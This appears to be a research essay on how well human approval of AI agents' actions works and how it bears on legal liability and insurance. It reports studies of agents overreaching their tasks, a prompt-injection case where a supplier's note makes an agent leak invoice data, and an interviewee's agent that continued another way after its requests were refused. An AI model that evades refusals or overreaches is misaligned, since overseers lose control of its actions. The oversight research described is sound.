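The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. For each of 12 pairs of applicants, the professionals chose who should get a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

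One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. Having a person make every decision therefore didn't stop a discriminatory system from changing the outcome, even when that person had been warned about it.

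Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, however, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. An earlier summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, although the systems had been trained on these same applicants and would probably do worse on new ones.

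In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An overseer who thinks this way is unlikely to object to a biased agent that suits the company.

In medical studies, AI advice has brought large benefits along with automation bias. In a 2023 study described by BrainFacts, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and AI advice raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Almost half of the remaining mistakes, or a little under 2% of all readings, came from automation bias, with clinicians failing to catch the AI's errors.

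Experienced professionals can also rely too much on machines. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

### When people overrule good advice

A reviewer can also do harm by refusing actions that were fine. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave high-quality AI predictions the wrong weight and so became no more accurate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone produced better results than AI combined with people.

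*An Economy of AI Agents* also describes Zhong's model of who should make the final decision, which depends on how likely each decision-maker is to correct an existing error compared with introducing a new one. For example, a reviewer might catch 60% of harmful actions and mistakenly refuse 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then for every 1,000 actions this reviewer prevents 0.6 harmful ones and blocks about ten harmless ones. Review is then worthwhile only if a harmful action does at least 17 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. Deleting a customer database easily meets that threshold, but sending a small refund to the wrong person may not.

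### Conditions that improve checking

The same experiments suggest when human review is more likely to work. Parasuraman's participants caught more failures when reliability varied or when they had no competing task. Skitka's students followed less bad advice after learning about automation bias. BrainFacts reports that users of a hiring tool did better when it rated candidates on several factors instead of giving a single score. For a refund agent, that would mean showing the reviewer the price paid, the reason for the refund and the customer's previous refunds, rather than just "refund recommended".

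Reviewers need time to check a request, but time alone may not be enough. A manager with seven seconds per refund cannot open the order record, so a longer minimum review time would at least make checking possible. However, slower responses did not help people find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments, and a bored reviewer can look at a prompt for 30 seconds without reading it.

A more demanding option is for reviewers to decide for themselves before they see the agent's decision. In Skitka's study, students without an automated aid missed only 3% of the events that students with one missed 41% of the time, so people can be very good at noticing problems when no machine does it for them. A shop employee could read the complaint and the order, write down the right refund, and only then see the agent's figure. Any difference would be obvious, and the employee would stay in practice.

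However, the employee now does most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge described a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well. Deciding all 400 of the shop's daily requests this way would take as long as having no agent, but deciding a random 5% would take only 80 minutes. The shop could also use this sample to estimate how often its agent is wrong, though with 20 refunds a day and an error rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain an error only about once every 50 working days.

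## What experiments on agent approval found

Studies of cockpits and baggage screening are only a rough guide to how people approve an AI agent's actions, but several 2026 studies tested approval prompts directly. Their catch rates varied widely. People refused 14% of dangerous commands in a coding experiment, but 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions in a simulated day with a personal assistant. The experiments used prompts like the ones products show by default, and none tested reviewers working under a legal mandate.

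### One dangerous command in a coding session

In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not why. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

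Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

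Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. Testers refused only 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer missed, where a second check would have been most useful, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' later rate was close to the 3% at which ordinary Claude Code users refuse commands of any kind. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could account for some of the fall. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it.

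With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem and could have pushed the figure in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake can be hard to recognise. The experiment covered only programming commands, so it is weak evidence about refunds or emails.

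Anthropic did not publish how many harmless actions the testers or its automated reviewer refused in this experiment. Without that count, the catch rates mean little, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The omission matters because the company was announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default.

The nearest substitute comes from March 2026, when Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions in its own employees' sessions. For an agent that takes 200 actions an hour, that is one mistaken block every 75 minutes, and the agent can usually find another way to continue. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, a sample so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission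 Gate*, tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests, where it missed 81% of unsafe actions and blocked 20% of harmless ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

Anthropic does not claim that its automated reviewer outperforms a careful person. In March its engineers called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The 13.6% is an estimate of how people typically answer prompts, and a careful reviewer could do much better.

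### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users did have something at stake. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 for harm meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

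Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so a difference in how often each kind of session is flagged could produce the gap by itself. Suppose ten of 10,000 manual sessions and ten of 10,000 automated sessions involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all twenty. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones overall, perhaps because long unattended runs look more suspicious, the serious cases would be 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated ones, despite being equally common. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of serious cases per 10,000 sessions of each kind.

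Users also chose their type of review, which could bias the comparison. A programmer might have kept manual approval for work on a live database, as Anthropic advises, and an agent can do more damage there than in a practice project. That would make manual approval look less safe than it is. The bias could also run against automated review, since automated sessions tend to be longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

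Some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. Many users had given Claude Code standing permission to run some shell commands without a prompt. The automated mode suspends the broadest of these permissions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two product settings as people use them than about human reviewers.

### A simulated day with a personal assistant

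Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who did not work in software. In August 2026, 113 US adults supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions belonged to the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

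- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

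| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
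| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who had to review every action let 40% of the overreach through, spending about eight seconds on each decision. The automated reviewer flagged every case of overreach, but it could only ask participants for a decision, and they approved almost half of the cases.

Rules that participants wrote before the agent started work blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

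People who chose "never" saw no prompts for that kind of action, so those who did see them may have been more permissive than average. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even when actions blocked by a "never" rule are counted as refusals, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only, which weakened the random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample. The study cannot show why people who had written rules approved more.

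Participants also approved actions they had ruled out when asked, before the task, what an assistant should do on its own. Prompts in the rules group covered 56 overreach actions of a kind the participant had said an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. People's stated limits therefore don't reliably predict what they will refuse.

Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, even though the arrangements differed in how much protection they gave. Similarly, people in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues valued even very slight control.

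### Why the catch rates differ so much

Yan's participants refused 60% of overreach when every action needed their approval, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands. Overreach is not always harmful, and many people would be glad to have an assistant call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that call raises the refusal rate in Yan's study to 68% and widens the gap.

Fatigue can explain only a small part of the difference between the studies, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers refused just 17% of dangerous prompts. The frequency of harmful actions probably matters more. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants were often reminded that the assistant could go wrong. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt per session.

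The prompts and the work also differed. A request to "read your private messages" is easier to judge than a shell command. Yan's participants only supervised, while the testers were coding, and Parasuraman's cockpit experiments found that people monitor automation much worse when they have other tasks. Nobody knows how much each difference contributed. An experiment could isolate the effect of how common harmful prompts are by varying only their share, from one in two to one in 200.

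A firm with a reliable agent should expect a result closer to the lower figure, because its reviewers may see harm even less often than Anthropic's testers did, and many will also have other work.

### What better information changes

Harmful actions can look harmless when an approval prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into "report.csv". The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file to recognize the problem.

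Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
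| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is uncertain, because the results are compatible with anything from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to four points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not the facts were organised.

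Half the requests were harmful, but people shown the short description approved most of the harmful ones. Evidently, frequent harmful requests don't make people good reviewers if the prompt leaves out information they need.

The better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests, which would matter a great deal if harmful requests were rare. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the rates in the table stayed the same, replacing the short description with the most detailed design would stop about 0.3 more harmful requests per 1,000. It would also lead people to refuse 58 more harmless ones and take nearly five hours longer. Even ignoring the extra time, the change would be worthwhile only if a harmful action were at least about 190 times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

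Some prompts could not show the danger of a command, however carefully someone read them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. After Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison raised a similar worry about a package whose instructions tell an agent to run an innocent-sounding download tool that steals data.

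Wu and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the command was the same but only one version did harm. Automated reviewers that read only text blocked both the harmful and harmless versions. The researchers' system first ran each command in an isolated container and gave a model a report of what had changed. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems, and only 1% of the harmless tasks were blocked. The researchers did not test people, but a person who sees only the command also lacks a report of what it would change.

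More information can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked agents' code by running tests and inspecting the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed hidden defects. They were as confident when they did badly as when they did well. Both studies concern checking an agent's work rather than approving its actions. In Hossain's approval study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when the prompt contained more facts.

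### What programmers do outside the laboratory

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Respondents were mostly describing product settings they could change, and volunteers for such a survey may care more about permissions than most programmers do.

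Only 14% of Anthropic's testers refused the command. If 48% had read every prompt carefully and recognised the danger, at least 48% would have refused. The two figures come from different groups, but the gap suggests that people overestimate how carefully they read, that reading a command often isn't enough to recognise the danger, or both.

The interviews suggest some reasons why attention slips. One programmer found careful reading exhausting, and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to finish a job, would not read the agent's code at all. Salerno and colleagues warn that a product should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired or in a hurry.

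Records of how people review finished code show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes on GitHub. They approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, where they also wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects did not rise.

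Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as they approved more. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. They had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule this out.

### Which actions people stop

People are most likely to stop an action when they can see its consequences and dislike them. In Yan's study, 79% of those approving every action refused a public post about their travels, but only 12% refused the call to the airport. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues made similar distinctions. Over 60% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% ruled out deletion altogether, although 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

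The number of prompts also matters. As a rough illustration, suppose a programmer catches 17% of dangerous commands among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If a dangerous command is equally likely to appear at any point, the programmer has an 11% chance of catching it in a session of 100 prompts and about a 6% chance in a session of 500.

Refusing an agent's request may not prevent the harm. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with those refusals. Anthropic and Yan counted a refusal as a success without testing whether the agent could get the same result another way, so their catch rates may overstate how much harm approval prevents.

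Approval therefore looks worth having for a few plainly worded decisions about publishing, spending or opening private records, where it may stop more than half of the unwanted actions. It is poor protection against a dangerous command that appears among hundreds of routine ones. A law that required approval of every action would create those long runs of prompts. To work, it would need penalties or training that made reviewers far more attentive than Anthropic's testers were.

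## Whether a human signature shields anyone from liability

Even a company whose reviewers catch few harmful actions might want their signatures for legal protection. The argument that this protection speeds up the adoption of agents has three premises:

1. When a person approves an agent's action, the blame for it moves to that person.
2. The provider or deployer can then expect to pay less for any harm.
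3. Companies that expect to pay less for harm deploy more agents.

The first premise is often true of public blame but rarely of legal liability, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' mistakes. The second is true mainly for providers, who can sometimes shift costs to their customers. There is almost no direct evidence on the third.

### How blame lands on the nearest person

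In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for human operators who take the blame for systems they barely control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored a filter problem for weeks. Newspapers still blamed human error. A reviewer whose approval prompt shows only the name of a script is in a similar position.

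In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the company reached a settlement with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

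Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction and that investigators had traced the fault before the story became public. An approval prompt makes it more likely that the operator will be blamed, because it leaves a record that someone saw the request and clicked "allow".

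Elish wrote about how Americans perceive blame, not about legal liability. She chose a few famous accidents, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

### Why the employer usually still pays

Suppose a shop employee approves an agent's $900 refund on a $60 kettle. The shop bears the loss, since the money came out of its account, even if colleagues blame the employee and the manager gives them a formal warning.

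If the mistake harms someone outside the shop, the employer is usually liable too. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people its employees carelessly injure while doing their jobs. Approving the agent's actions is part of this employee's job, so a careless approval gives the victim another ground for suing the shop. The victim could often sue the employee as well, but the shop is more likely to have insurance and enough money to pay. California also requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur doing their work.

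An employee who approves fraudulent refunds for a friend may be acting outside the scope of the job, in which case the employer may not be liable. Some professionals also take on personal duties when they sign.

Under US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and they cannot pass this duty to software. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking it.

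The firm shared the penalty in that case, as the federal rules normally require. But in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and removed them from the case, while releasing their firm without sanction because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse. This case is the best support for the first premise, since the individuals bore the whole penalty. However, the lawyers' signatures would not have protected the firm without those precautions.

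Fear of liability can also influence what a reviewer decides. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge hypothetical doctors whose patients had come to harm. Accepting an AI's advice to provide standard care reduced doctors' risk of liability, but rejecting its advice to depart from standard care gave no similar protection. If jurors think this way, a reviewer worried about being sued has a reason to agree with the AI.

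### One loss and three parties

Now suppose the shop uses a coding agent to tidy its files. The agent asks to run a clean-up command, an employee clicks "allow", and the command deletes the customer database. The shop spends $50,000 rebuilding it, and customers lose $10,000 in gift-card balances.

| Party | Why it might pay | What the employee's approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The agent was defective, or its prompt hid what the command would do | The provider can argue that the shop accepted the risk |
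| Deployer (the shop) | It pays for its own repairs and owes customers their balances | Its claim against the provider gets weaker, but it still owes the customers |
| Employee | The shop or a customer could sue, though this is rare | A record now names the person who allowed the command |

The shop's contract with the provider will probably matter more than the click. Providers commonly make customers responsible for checking what an AI system produces. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals, for example, required users to evaluate output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The terms also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and the past year's payments for the service.

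If the shop pays $200 a month and its contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $2,400, or 4% of its $60,000 loss. The limit applies whether or not anyone approved the command. A review clause helps the provider argue that it owes nothing, but the cap already eliminates most of the provider's potential liability to this customer. Courts may refuse to enforce such a cap in some circumstances, such as deliberate wrongdoing.

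A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The gift-card holders never accepted the provider's terms, so the cap does not stop them from suing the provider. Asking the shop for their balances would be simpler, though, and the employee's approval gives the shop no reason to refuse.

### An answer that nobody reviewed

In one Canadian case, a company had no human reviewer to blame for its chatbot's advice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But a page on the airline's website said customers could not claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

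In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

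An employee's approval of the chatbot's answer probably would not have protected Air Canada from liability. If the employee had checked the policy and reasonably misread it, the airline could have cited the check as evidence of care. But if the employee had approved the answer without looking, the airline would have been responsible for the employee's carelessness as well as the chatbot's error.

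The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it came from a tribunal rather than a court, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent takes actions. Still, the ruling suggests that deployers cannot escape liability simply by leaving people out of the process.

The award was also too small to justify much checking. If a reviewer costs C$0.50 per answer and catches every error, review saves money only when more than one answer in about 1,600 would lead to such an award. At the 14% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the threshold is one in about 230. Most customers would not spend 15 months pursuing C$812, so there would be far fewer awards than wrong answers.

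### Review as evidence for and against a firm

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, a comparison similar to the break-even formula for an approval prompt.

In the database example, a $0.50 review with a 14% catch rate would be worthwhile if the command had more than about a one in 16,800 chance of causing the $60,000 loss. By this test, a shop that let its agent run commands riskier than that without review would look careless. A shop that required approval could cite its policy, training and record of refusals as evidence of care.

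The same records could help a claimant. Suppose the manager who approves 500 decisions in an hour lets through one that injures a customer. A log showing no refusals and about seven seconds per decision would suggest that the shop knew it needed a check but did not allow time for one. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a reviewer can be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine in practice, and the customer's lawyer would use the log to argue that this happened here.

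Low catch rates could protect a firm that has no reviewer. A claimant generally has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If typical reviewers miss most dangerous commands, the firm could argue that a reviewer would probably have missed this one too. A court might answer that the law requires a careful reviewer, not a typical one, and that a clearer approval prompt would have made the danger obvious.

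### California closes one defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously probably changed little by itself. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of a defendant who had used this defence successfully, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

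AB 316 still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Legislators amended the bill to make this clear after the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, worried that courts might exclude such evidence. Under the law, a provider can no longer argue that its agent acted alone, but it can argue that the shop's employee approved the action. This may even make a human signature more valuable to providers, since they have lost the other argument.

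A jury can divide responsibility among several parties, as one did with a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. Suppose a jury would have put 40% of the blame for the customers' $10,000 loss on the provider and 60% on the shop. If evidence of the employee's approval persuaded the jury to cut the provider's share to 20%, $2,000 of the cost would move from the provider to the shop, and the customers would receive the same amount.

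### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, is tougher on providers. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defects, even if nobody was negligent. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

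Under the directive, the effect of an approval depends on who gave it. Suppose a clinic's defective agent proposes a dangerous dose, a nurse approves it, and the patient is injured. The nurse is a third party, so under Article 13 the approval does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may still be able to recover some of the money from the clinic under national law.

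Liability can differ when the person who approved the action is also the person it harms. If a home user clicks "allow" and a defective agent deletes the family photos, the manufacturer can argue that the user was at fault, and a court may reduce or refuse compensation. An approval prompt could therefore protect a consumer product's provider more than a hospital system's.

Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. Claude Code users approve almost every prompt, so the user could reply that careless approval was foreseeable. An agent that relied on vague prompts to prevent serious damage might then be defective because of that reliance.

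Article 15 forbids manufacturers from using contract terms to avoid or limit their liability to the injured person. The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, unless the defendant proves otherwise. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, poor oversight features could make a claim against the provider easier to win.

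However, the directive covers few of the losses in this section's examples. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. They cannot claim for a mistaken refund or the loss of a shop's customer database. The directive also mostly excludes deployers, unless they substantially modify a product and so take on a manufacturer's liability.

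A second EU law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue careless deployers. It would have presumed causation in some cases and let courts request evidence from AI providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) recounts that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew it that October. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that national law therefore generally still governs claims based on fault. If a firm uses one agent across the EU, the same careless approval may have different consequences in different countries.

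### What insurers exclude and what they ask

Insurance can protect a firm more reliably than a signature, but some insurers are excluding AI from their cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions, the broadest of which stops a firm's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A lawyer interviewed for the article had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

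Insurers worry about errors that repeat. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire production run of faulty goods before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. A careful reviewer might catch such an error early, which would give insurers a reason to care about human approval.

Yet the new exclusions seem to depend on whether AI was involved, not on whether a person approved the result. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026) quotes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced for claims against company directors and for professional errors. The exclusion applies to losses attributable to the use of AI, which it defines to include systems that produce recommendations. A manager who accepted an agent's recommendation after a full review could still lose cover. Jones Day, a law firm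 that advises policyholders, argues that courts should read such exclusions narrowly.

A firm may hold several insurance policies and still have no cover for a claim involving AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately. For example, if an AI hiring agent rejects older applicants, employment practices insurance would normally cover their lawsuit, but absolute AI exclusions have begun to appear in those policies too.

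Cyber insurance has changed less. Insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies generally require a security event, such as a break-in. If an agent makes an expensive decision using access the firm deliberately gave it, some insurers may not treat the loss as a cyber event. An employee's approval could make coverage even less likely, because it would be further evidence that the firm authorised the action.

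Approval may matter more when a firm applies for insurance than when it makes a claim. The insurance broker Lockton warns that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Risk Management Magazine, 2026) advises firms to know whether human review is mandatory before anyone acts on AI output. If insurers offered cover only to firms that require approval, the requirement could help cautious firms adopt agents, though this effect has not yet been documented.

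A firm that promises human approval also has to keep it in place. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer had misstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The two sides agreed to void the policy. A firm could face the same problem if it told its insurer that people approved every payment and then let employees switch off the approval prompts.

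### Whether lower liability brings more agents

Moving a cost from the provider to the deployer does not necessarily increase adoption. If a review clause saves the provider $1,000 a year in expected claims but costs the shop the same amount, the provider can charge less, but the shop has more reason not to buy, and the two effects could cancel out. Adoption is more likely to rise if the shop underestimates the risk, or if the cost falls on someone with no say in the purchase, such as a customer who never claims compensation. In the second case, the signature would increase the use of agents by leaving victims to pay for some of the harm.

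No published study appears to isolate the effect of liability on agent deployment. The company surveys on human checks cannot do so because they do not compare similar firms under different liability rules.

Research on medical technology shows why it is hard to predict whether liability will slow or speed adoption. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied US suppliers of the plastics used in medical implants. When the suppliers' risk of being sued rose sharply, innovation in implants fell substantially. But in an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer new medical device patents. One explanation is that health care providers who fear lawsuits will pay for technology that makes treatment safer. Similarly, a shop that remained liable despite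 an employee's signature might delay buying an agent or look for a better one.

Researchers could use the new insurance exclusions to test whether liability affects how firms use agents. The exclusions usually take effect when a policy renews, so researchers could compare firms that renewed in January with similar firms that did not renew until December. If liability matters, the January group should have been the first to cut back its agents or require human approval for them. The comparison would work best where an insurer applied the exclusion to all its customers, because an insurer that chose only its riskiest customers would be singling out firms that already used agents differently.

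## How a human reviewer can take a system outside stricter rules

Human approval can change which rules apply to an agent, though it rarely removes a company's liability after the agent does harm. Several laws restrict a decision only if no person took a real part in it, so a company can avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer. These laws give companies a reason to choose human approval without requiring it.

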